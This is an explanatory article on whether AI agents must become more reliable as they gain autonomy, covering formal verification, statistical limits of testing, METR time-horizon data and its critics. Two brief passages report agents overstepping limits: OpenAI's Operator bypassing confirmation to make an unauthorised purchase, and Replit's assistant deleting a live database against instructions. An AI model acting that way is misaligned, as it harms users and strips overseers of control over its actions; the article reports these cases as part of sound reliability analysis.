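# Can verification keep pace with AI capability? The argument that reliability must scale with autonomy, and its critics

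## What is the argument that reliability must scale with autonomy?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that can take actions such as editing files, sending messages and moving money, as well as produce text. Engineers have long asked how sure people should be that a machine works before letting it act alone, and what evidence could show that it does. These questions matter more for AI agents the longer they work without supervision. Some researchers argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more freedom it has to act, and that past some point only systematic verification, perhaps only mathematical proof, can show that it is reliable enough. Verification means showing that a system meets a stated requirement. The argument draws on safety engineering, where aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical limits on how often a system may fail dangerously,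 and on formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software.

### An agent that pays invoices

A firm might receive a few thousand supplier invoices a month and give an agent the job of paying them. With the least autonomy, the agent matches each invoice to a purchase order and drafts a payment, which a clerk approves or rejects before any money moves. With more autonomy, it pays anything under, say, $500 by itself and passes the rest to the clerk. With the most, it runs the account for weeks, deciding what to pay and when, updating suppliers' bank details and answering their queries, and a person looks at the result at the end of the month.

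Handling money is a fair test case for agent reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer-service requests and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models tested.

Several published scales describe this increase in autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The firm's clerk is an approver at the drafting level and little more than an observer at the whole-account level. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sorts agents by how independently they may act. The least independent only observe, others propose actions or act after human approval, and the most independent act alone within a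 bounded authority or delegate part of it to other agents. The small-sums agent and the whole-account agent can share a level on that scale because both act alone within limits, even though the whole-account agent's limits are wider. That difference matters a great deal for the argument about reliability, so autonomy is best understood as how much a system does, for how long and with what powers, before a person checks it.

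Capability is what a system can do at its best or typical performance on a task, while reliability is the probability that it does what is required over a stated period and under stated conditions. An agent that can process the most complicated invoice on a good run is capable, but it may not be reliable enough to process the next two thousand without a wrong payment. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, to cover whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, withstands small changes in its instructions and tools, signals when it is likely to fail, and does limited damage when it does fail. They treat these properties as independent of raw capability, so a weaker system can be highly reliable within its limits and a stronger one can be erratic.

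### The four premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. More autonomy means more actions, larger powers and fewer human checks.
2. To hold expected harm constant, the system must therefore fail less often per action.
3. Beyond some level, testing cannot show that failures are that rare.
4. So developers need systematic verification, in the strongest version formal proof, and verification has to advance as fast as capability does.

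Premise 1 is close to true by definition, but it also has some practical content. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), which proposes five levels of autonomy that an organisation might allow its agents, adds that actions become harder to reverse and failures harder to contain as the level rises. At the drafting level, the clerk can catch a wrong bank account number before the money leaves. At the whole-account level, the firm may learn of the error only when the real supplier complains. Human checks can also fail, so a firm can wrongly believe that its agent is at the drafting level. Rabanser and colleagues cite OpenAI's Operator, an agent that bypassed the user's confirmation and made an unauthorised purchase.

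Premise 2 relies on expected harm being the number of actions times the chance of failure per action times the average harm per failure. If the average harm per failure stays the same, an agent that takes ten times as many actions needs a tenth of the failure rate to keep expected harm constant. This doesn't hold when a human reviews the output, because an error that the reviewer rejects does almost no harm. In *New Paper*, a post that accompanies their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe a reliability "discount" for tools whose output someone reviews. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own.

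A firm doesn't have to hold harm constant, though. If the agent saves three clerks' wages, the firm might reasonably accept a few more wrong payments. Premise 2 is most convincing where other people bear the harm or where no saving could make up for it, which is probably why its defenders so often use aircraft and reactors as examples.

Premise 3 is about samples. If the firm can tolerate only one misdirected payment in a million, processing a thousand test invoices without an error is almost no evidence that the system meets that standard. Live invoices will also differ from the test set, and fraudsters will have written some of them.

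The last clause of premise 4, about pace, depends on an assumption missing from the list, that people will hand over more control whenever systems improve. An article from MIT Sloan, the business school, urges firms to verify agents' output as fast as they deploy agents, and to scale automation only as fast as they can trust it. But deployment doesn't have to rise with capability. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision separate from what the agent can do. The firm could buy a far stronger model next year and keep it drafting payments for the clerk. The assumption is therefore a prediction about buyers and managers, and likely a good one, since an agent that needs a clerk for every payment saves less money. It doesn't cover a system capable enough to get around whatever limits its owners set.

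### Testing, proof and what a proof leaves unchecked

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. Suppose the firm specifies that the agent must never pay the same invoice number twice. Verifying the agent means showing that it obeys this rule, while validating the rule means checking that it is the one the firm wants. This rule isn't quite what the firm wants, because if a supplier resends an old bill under a new number, the agent will pay it twice without breaking the rule. According to *Separating Capability from Permission*, once agents carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, their failures more often come from errors of design or specification than from mistakes in execution. If that is right, validation, like verification, becomes more important as autonomy increases, and the four premises understate the work required because they cover only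 verification.

Testing means running the system on chosen cases. Formal verification uses mathematical methods to prove or disprove that a system is correct with respect to a formal specification, according to the definition adopted in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025). The paper's example is a robot that patrols a nuclear storage facility under a small supervising controller with three modes. The controller slows the robot when the radiation reading passes a first threshold and halts it past a second, after which the robot waits for someone to retrieve it. A simulation tries some sequences of readings, while a model checker, a program that works through a mathematical model of the system, covers every sequence of events that the model allows.

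The proof covers only the behaviour that the model allows. If the radiation sensor sticks at a low reading and the model doesn't include that fault, the robot drives on into the radiation even though the proof is still valid.

The trusted base, as engineers call it, is everything that a proof does not check but that must be right for the proof to mean what it says. For example, in November 2026 Google DeepMind presented proofs about libsignal, the reference code for the Signal messenger's encryption protocol. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proofs run to about 6.5 million lines in Lean, a proof assistant, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. They rest on some 26,000 unproved lines of specification and machine description. That is 0.4% of the length of the proofs, which is a very good ratio, but it is still as much text as a thick book, and a mistake in it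 could undo the result. The proofs also assume that the low-level cryptographic components are correct.

### Three conclusions of different strength

Researchers who accept that autonomy raises the stakes disagree about how much follows. The weakest conclusion is that reliability must rise, and this is the position of Rabanser and colleagues. The last of their four recommendations reads "Reliability requirements should scale with the degree of agent autonomy." They ask for better measurement. Developers should run agents many times on the same task and vary the wording and the tools, and an organisation might set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a pilot into live use. In their post, they estimate that accuracy in high-stakes autonomous work would have to reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before the unpredictability of the remaining errors stopped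 mattering. They nowhere make proof a condition of deployment.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) builds a similar idea into a certification scheme for business software. Each step up in autonomy requires a larger set of simulated scenarios and a higher pass mark. The paper calls this an axiom of its framework rather than a theorem. That is candid, because engineers must still choose how many scenarios to add and how far to raise the pass mark. The scheme also shows that someone can accept premises 1 and 2 and respond with more testing. For the small-sums agent, whose worst single payment is $500, more testing may well be enough.

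A stronger conclusion is that developers need systematic assurance, meaning an explicit argument with evidence that bounds the risk. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices face exceptionally strict safety certification. They argue that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical and should then meet standards at least as strict. Above some threshold of risk or capability, they say, developers should have to show that their systems meet these standards, and tests alone will not be enough to show it. They propose combining a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a safety specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative guarantee.

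The comparison with aircraft is not enough to support this conclusion. Rabanser and colleagues draw on the same industries, and even cite the same American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but they call for better metrics. The comparison supports a standard of reliability, while the choice of method depends on the separate claim that testing cannot show that a system meets it. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a historical case for that claim. They report that about a quarter of the bridges of the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for theory over trial and error, but weaker evidence for formal proof, since they credit engineers' understanding of structures and don't mention machine-checked proofs.

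The paper is less strict about proof than its title suggests. A guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation. The paper also calls for investment in cheaper empirical methods and grants that its approach may not be the only route to a guarantee.

People who verify robots reach a similar position without mentioning superintelligence. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop whose cases included drones in mines, an underwater vehicle that follows pipes, and a robot that grasps space debris. They call the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved issue and judge that moving to true autonomy requires a "step change" in how engineers understand and apply verification. Abeywickrama and colleagues add that the argument for a system's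 safety has to change along with the system, because updates and new surroundings can invalidate assumptions that held at design time.

The strongest conclusion is that only proof is enough. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) defend it in *Provably safe systems* for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. (Both later co-authored the milder paper with Dalrymple and colleagues.) They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, a result in logic by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find and a malicious one will use. They therefore consider passing evaluations necessary for safety but never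 sufficient.

The logic holds for a finite system that the axioms describe completely, because one could in principle search all its states. It holds less well when the axioms leave out part of the world, because a proof may be missing only because the description is incomplete. Even when a proof exists, it may be far too long for anyone to find, just as a flaw may be too hard for any attacker to find.

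Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world where AGI turns out to be safe from one where people have extremely high confidence that it is. Their claim that proof is the only path that *guarantees* safety is about the second world. It is easier to accept than their other claim, that proof is likely the only way to avoid existential risk.

The weaker versions of the argument concern how often an agent makes mistakes. Tegmark and Omohundro worry about an adversary who searches for the one input that breaks the system, against whom an average failure rate means little. The whole-account agent already faces a mild form of this threat from a supplier who tries forged invoices until one gets through. Tegmark and Omohundro's remedy is to minimize the part of the system that must be trusted. AI may write the code and the proof, but never the program that checks the proof. That program can be very short,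 and they cite a checker for the Metamath proof system that is 300 lines of Python.

### Where the critics disagree

Some object to premise 2 on the grounds that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, which would make a separate requirement redundant. One can also object to premise 3 because testing can include more than simple trial runs. Adversarial tests, randomised simulations and independent backup components all support stronger bounds, as Dalrymple and colleagues themselves accept.

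Critics object most to premise 4. One objection is that nobody can write a specification for open-ended behaviour, where even "harm" has no agreed definition. Another is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough for a proof about the model to be a good guide to what will happen. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible and notes that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physics is next revised. The commercial objection is that a developer who waits for verification will lose to one who does not.

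## Why would more autonomy call for more reliability, and has reliability kept up?

The expected harm in premise 2 depends heavily on how many of the agent's errors a person catches in time. Suppose the firm receives 2,000 invoices a month and its agent gets 0.5% of them wrong, resulting in ten bad payments if no one checks. A clerk who reviews every draft and catches nine of the ten errors lets one through. If a bad payment costs $1,000 on average, the firm loses $1,000 a month with the clerk and $10,000 without. To bring the loss back down to $1,000 without the clerk, the agent would have to cut its error rate to 0.05%.

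Some errors also keep doing damage until someone finds them. If an agent replaces a supplier's bank details with a fraudster's, every later payment meant for that supplier goes to the fraudster. Such an error lasts, on average, for half the time between checks, so a firm that moves from daily to monthly checks leaves it in place about thirty times as long. This is probably the best reason to think that reliability has to rise with autonomy, because it applies even to an agent that does the same work with less oversight.

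### When one bad step spoils the job

A job with many steps needs more reliability per step if any mistake ruins the whole job. When each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. To complete 1,000 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 99.99% per step.

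Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has compared the way errors build up to compound interest. According to Fortune (2025), he described the chance of a right answer after 5,000 steps with a 1% error rate as "random". Multiplying 99% by itself 5,000 times gives a much lower chance, less than one in a billion billion. Agents do finish some very long jobs, so either their error rate per step is far below 1% or many of their mistakes don't spoil the result.

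One wrong payment usually leaves the others intact, though, so a month of 2,000 invoices is not a single 2,000-step job. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, makes the same distinction on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. At 99.9% reliability per invoice, the agent makes about two wrong payments a month. Its chance of a month with no mistakes is only 14%, but that matters only to a firm that needs every payment to be right.

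Errors do compound within each invoice. If paying one takes ten steps, such as reading the amount, finding the purchase order and checking for duplicates, 99.9% reliability per step becomes about 99% per invoice, or about twenty wrong payments a month. An agent that runs the whole account is also closer to doing one long job, because a wrong bank number can misdirect every later payment to that supplier.

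### A half-life for agents

METR tries to measure how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both describe how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended.

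The Oxford researcher Toby Ord noticed that a very simple rule fits these data fairly well. In Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Success then decays as a radioactive substance does, and the 50% horizon, written *T*₅₀, is the agent's half-life. On a task of length *t*, the agent succeeds with probability

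*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀).

Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*, which is *T*₅₀ × ln *p* / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of ten hours could do tasks of a little over three hours at 80% reliability, but only tasks of about nine minutes at 99%. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the task length by about ten.

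Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. This is the same *p*ⁿ formula, with *n* measured in minutes of human work instead of steps. He thought it suggested that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

If the rule held, the horizons at every success rate would double together, so reliability would keep pace with capability after a delay. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports nearly equal doubling times, 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 for the 80% horizon. Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. Progress has since sped up, and at the four-month doubling time reported by Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),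 the delay would be about two years. But a firm that gives models longer tasks as soon as the 50% horizon reaches them would still see half of those tasks fail, however fast the models improved.

### The shortfall at 80%

METR's own figures allow a check of the half-life rule. The last column below multiplies each 50% horizon by 0.322.

| Anthropic model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon on the half-life rule |
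|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at least 5 h 09 min |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord's own example, roughly fits the half-life rule, but Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is less than a third of what the rule predicts. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, taken from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, falls short by at least two hours, and probably more, because METR's task suite is too easy to put an upper limit on the model's 50% horizon. The first two models were tested on METR's older suite and Mythos Preview on its newer one, so we can't tell from the table whether the gap is closing. The gap was already present in METR's original paper, where 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the rule predicts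 about three times shorter.

All of these figures are noisy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. Human task time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. Claude Opus 4.5's 27-minute horizon falls within that range, where a small change in an agent's success rate could move its horizon a long way.

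Even so, the shortfall matters to anyone using a published horizon to judge whether an agent is reliable. For Claude Opus 4.5, the half-life rule gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. A curve of the kind METR fits, drawn through the two published points and extended to 99%, gives about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, and much better models have come out since. But an invoice might take a clerk five minutes, and a 50% horizon of nearly five hours doesn't show whether the agent can process one correctly 99 times out of 100.

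### Do agents get safer as a task goes on?

One explanation for the shortfall is that an agent's risk of failing drops as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one number, κ, to the half-life rule. The risk is constant when κ is 1, rises over time when κ is above 1, and falls when κ is below 1. Every model had a κ below 1. The leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9, and the human testers were at about 0.37. If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower κ does better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

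Larger models had a lower failure rate overall, but Hamilton found no link between a model's size and its κ. If that is right, scaling makes agents fail less often without making their risk of failure fall during a task the way it does for people. He warns against reading too much into this, since the data are limited and his curve fits no better than METR's.

After seeing this, Ord dropped his assumption of a constant half-life in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He noted that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, and he now calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

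He may have changed it too quickly. An agent might fail some tasks almost at once and rarely fail others of the same length. The failures would then come early, and the remaining tasks would look increasingly safe even if the risk within each task never changed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like METR's can arise in this way when it is shallow enough, meaning that the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. All three models in the table meet that condition or come within a rounding error of it. Such a curve can't show whether risk falls during a task, however well METR measures it.

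Zhao's solution is to compare repeated runs of the same task. If all tasks of a given length carried the same risk, a second success would be as uncertain as the first, whereas if each task were either easy or hopeless, the second run would have the same result as the first. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no model for which the evidence clearly favoured a falling risk. For five frontier models in the older data, the estimates suggested a rising risk. Zhao cautions that this result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and that it might only mean that human time is a loose measure of difficulty.

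It matters more to the firm whether the agent fails on the same invoices each time. METR reports that on tasks of about two hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to Zhao, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. So a good part of the failure is repeatable. If the agent always fails on credit notes in foreign currency, the firm can find this out and send those to the clerk, which it couldn't do if the errors were random.

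### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested the reliability of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service simulation. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats. Afterwards they asked each agent how confident it was, and had a language model check whether it had broken any rules.

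Over those two years, overall reliability rose much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents' stated confidence came closer to their real success rate, and the newest models broke fewer rules. But agents that could solve a task often still didn't solve it on every attempt, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Many models also did worse when someone rephrased a request, though they handled tool failures well.

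The headline result needs careful interpretation because the scores deliberately exclude accuracy. Outcome consistency, for example, is (2*p* − 1)² for a task that the agent solves in a fraction *p* of its runs. Five successes out of five score 1 and four out of five score 0.36, but five failures out of five also score 1. This is a reasonable measure of whether behaviour is repeatable, but not of the probability that the agent does what is required, which rises whenever accuracy does. Rabanser and colleagues found that the remaining errors are nearly as erratic as before, but there may be far fewer of them.

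Expected harm depends most directly on how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are. Rabanser and colleagues measured both but left them out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. The newest models broke rules less often than earlier ones. The study is therefore weaker evidence against premise 2 than its summary graph suggests, although two benchmarks with one agent design each provide limited evidence either way.

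They also answer the objection that capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true of a model that never makes mistakes, but reply that no current model is close to that on realistic tasks. Two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how well people can plan around their errors. A reporter for Fortune (2026) watched Anthropic's Claude Cowork struggle at first with a simple spreadsheet sorting job and later build a sophisticated budget forecast without apparent trouble, and few managers would have guessed which of the two to check.

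### Later figures

Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap* collects results from ten recent benchmarks and argues that agents are not ready for most office work. It cites the Princeton study, in which GPT-5.5 committed medium- or high-severity violations on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%. These percentages are rough because they come from so few tasks, but if the 6% rate held for invoices, it would mean 120 violations a month.

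Two of the benchmarks involve money, and they show different patterns of failure. On a τ-bench set about banking, the best model succeeded on 37% of single attempts and on all four attempts at 21% of tasks. Independent attempts at equally hard tasks would have made the second figure 2%, so the model was mostly solving the same tasks each time. On TaxBench, built from real clients' tax questions, the best model succeeded on 78% of single attempts and on all five attempts at 29% of questions, which matches what independent attempts at equally hard questions would give. Unless the 29% was calculated from the 78%, the model's errors on TaxBench are almost random, and sorting cases beforehand would not catch them.

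Benchmarks of this kind are weak evidence of the trend, because their designers aim for tasks that current models fail. They also predate some of the newest models. Evidence from real work would be better, and Ramez Naam has begun to collect it. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from inside OpenAI and reports that the 80% horizon on its staff's research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The figures cover one company over four months, and the tasks that staff delegate may change as the models do. But they measure the success rate that matters for delegation, and they do so on work that somebody wanted done.

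In November 2026, METR also published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, capabilities kept growing exponentially on tasks where a program could check the answer, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI to be useful. Agents may be becoming reliable fastest where their mistakes are easiest to find. If so, they would become reliable at checking the arithmetic on invoices sooner than at judging whether a supplier's explanation is honest.

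### Errors that someone can catch or undo

Agents can recover from most mistakes, but the *p*ⁿ calculation treats every mistake as fatal. For example, an agent that misreads an amount may notice the error when the total doesn't match the purchase order. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps, correcting nine in ten of those mistakes raises its chance of getting through 100 steps from 37% to 90%. METR's original paper found that newer agents were much better at adapting after a mistake, while an older one tended to repeat the failed action.

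This is a good objection to the formula, but more autonomy still calls for more reliability. Even if *p* is the chance that a step leaves no *unrepaired* error, it has to rise as the number of steps grows. An agent also has to notice an error before it can repair it. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents' confidence separated their successes from their failures, and found improvement on τ-bench but almost none on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse. METR's tasks may also overstate how well agents recover from mistakes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's admission that very few of its tasks are "punishing". A programmer can run the code again after a mistake, but money sent to a fraudster may never be recovered.

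The harm a failure does can matter more than how often it happens. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 invoices a month and pays 2% of them twice, always to honest suppliers who return the money after an email that takes $20 of a clerk's time. Those errors cost the firm $800 a month. Another agent might go wrong on only one invoice in a thousand but lose $5,000 to a fraudster each time, or $10,000 a month. It fails one-twentieth as often as the first agent but costs the firm over twelve times as much. The firm may therefore gain more from making payments reversible, for instance by holding any payment to a changed bank account for three days, than from buying a better model. This works only where somebody can reverse the action. Rabanser and colleagues cite the coding assistant from the software company Replit, which deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it.

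People fail too. In the METR data that Ord examined, human testers succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A firm that demands 99.99% reliability from an agent may never have measured how reliable its clerks are, and the sensible standard for an agent that replaces them is their error rate and the cost of their errors. The human success rate fell more slowly on long tasks than the half-life rule implies, and was still above 20% at twelve hours. Ord cautioned that this could come from averaging people of different ability.

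Unlike a million clerks, a million copies of one model are also likely to share their blind spots. Suppose 10,000 firms use the same agent, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying a forged invoice on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten firms lose money every day, and banks and insurers can plan for that. If the copies all fail together, all 10,000 firms pay on about one day in a thousand, and none pay on the other days. The average harm is the same, but a bank that can refund ten customers may not be able to refund 10,000, so the average understates the danger.

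The unanimous runs in METR's data are some evidence that copies of an agent fail together, though they come from repeated attempts at one task rather than from different firms' accounts. Zhao also cites an analysis in which the 50% horizon was only about 2.3 times shorter for succeeding on four out of four runs than for succeeding on a single run. If all tasks shared the same constant risk of failure, it would be four times shorter. Repeatable failures let the firm learn which invoices to send to the clerk, but they also make a second copy of the agent a poor checker of the first.

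For now, many organisations respond to unreliable agents by giving them less to do between checks. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot became erratic in long conversations in 2023, the company limited the length of conversations. Arachne cites a survey from early 2026 in which 68% of agents in live use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed about 90% of the time, which is tolerable when a person is about to check the work.

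## Can testing show that a system is reliable enough?

A firm that wants to drop the checks needs to know how often its agent makes mistakes. It could run the agent on a large batch of invoices and count the errors. If it finds none, the error rate may still be above zero, but the firm can work out how high it could plausibly be.

If the agent gets each invoice wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets *n* in a row right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*np*), which drops to 5% when *np* is about 3. An agent with an error rate above 3/*n* would therefore have less than a 5% chance of processing *n* invoices without an error. So if a test of *n* invoices finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

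How much testing this takes depends on the target. In the earlier example, the firm needed an error rate of 0.05% to do without its clerk, so it would have to test the system on 6,000 invoices, or three months' worth, without a mistake. Showing that at most one payment in a million goes wrong takes three million clean trials, or 125 years at 2,000 invoices a month. A single mistake raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. Showing that an aircraft system fails at most once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years.

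The agent also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. If its true error rate is exactly 0.05%, it has a 5% chance of processing 6,000 invoices without a mistake. At 0.01%, the chance is only 55%.

Most benchmarks are far too small to show that a system is reliable enough. An agent that solved all 165 GAIA tasks used by Rabanser and colleagues could still fail as many as 1.8% of similar tasks, and one that solved all 26 of their airline tasks could fail as many as 11%. Running each task five times adds little information, because repeated runs tend to succeed or fail together.

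### The limits that aviation ran into

Aircraft software engineers met this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. They calculated that testing until the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

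Butler and Finelli also looked at two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. In an experiment whose data they reused, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six bugs. They extended the trends for all six programs in that experiment and found that the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the reliability target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

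The other shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Testing can't establish independence at the level required, because rare joint failures take as long to find as any other rare failures.

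Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by considering what a reasonable observer should believe after a test without failures. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that a system survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After a thousand hours without a failure, the system therefore has a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand and about a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. Anyone who wants to be more confident than that needs another basis for that confidence, such as knowledge of how the system was designed.

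A developer's track record doesn't add much. By the formula Littlewood and Strigini use, if a method of building software has succeeded nine times out of nine, the chance that it succeeds the tenth time is 10/11. Fixing bugs also brings diminishing returns, since the common ones appear first. In one military system they studied, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

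These arguments strongly support premise 3, that beyond some level testing can't show that failures are rare enough. They give less support to premise 4, that developers then need proof. Butler and Finelli wrote that for systems this reliable, no experiment could settle whether formal verification works better than the voting scheme. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler did call for formal mathematical methods in life-critical systems, but thought them practical only for systems designed with proof in mind. Littlewood and Strigini were more sceptical, and didn't think any class of problems was yet understood well enough for a proof to give almost complete assurance.

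Aviation relied on good development practice for its software, rather than on tests or proofs that it was reliable enough. The industry's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours excludes software faults, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. Its software guidance set no numerical target, on the grounds that no available method could give enough confidence in one. People who argue that AI should meet aviation's standard are therefore citing a number that nobody had shown aircraft software to meet before it flew.

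British nuclear guidance from the same period instead barred assessors from ever assuming that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection also had to have a separate safety mechanism. For the invoice agent, this could be a short conventional program that blocks any payment above $500 or to a recently changed bank account. The agent then doesn't need to be nearly as reliable, and a fixed rule is less likely than a second language model to make the same mistakes as the agent.

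### When tests are fast and cheap

Butler and Finelli made one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. A flight-control program has to handle ten or more inputs a second for hours, so a realistic test takes about as long as the flight. If a system instead receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 months.

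The invoice agent fits this exception quite well. If it spends a minute on each invoice, a thousand copies can process three million invoices in 50 hours, at a cost a software company could easily afford. But someone has to check whether each payment was right. At five minutes per payment, that would take clerks 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years. The firm could instead test the agent on its own archive, which usually records the right payment. But ten years of invoices come to 240,000, and processing them all without an error would support an upper bound on the error rate of only one in 80,000.

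Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about simulation in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Faster computers had made very long tests possible, and the main doubts were now whether the simulated environment was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct. They also complained that other authors had read their earlier paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on how reliable anyone can show software to be. They wrote that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can practically collect.

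### How many miles are enough?

Self-driving cars are a good test case because their failures are easy to define and human drivers have a known record. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as people. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about twelve and a half years.

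That assumes a perfect record. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a trial with a good chance of showing it would take 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same fleet. If they were 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles, because smaller differences are harder to tell from luck. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so for them a clean record of 3.9 million miles would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish the cars' safety before release by test-driving alone.

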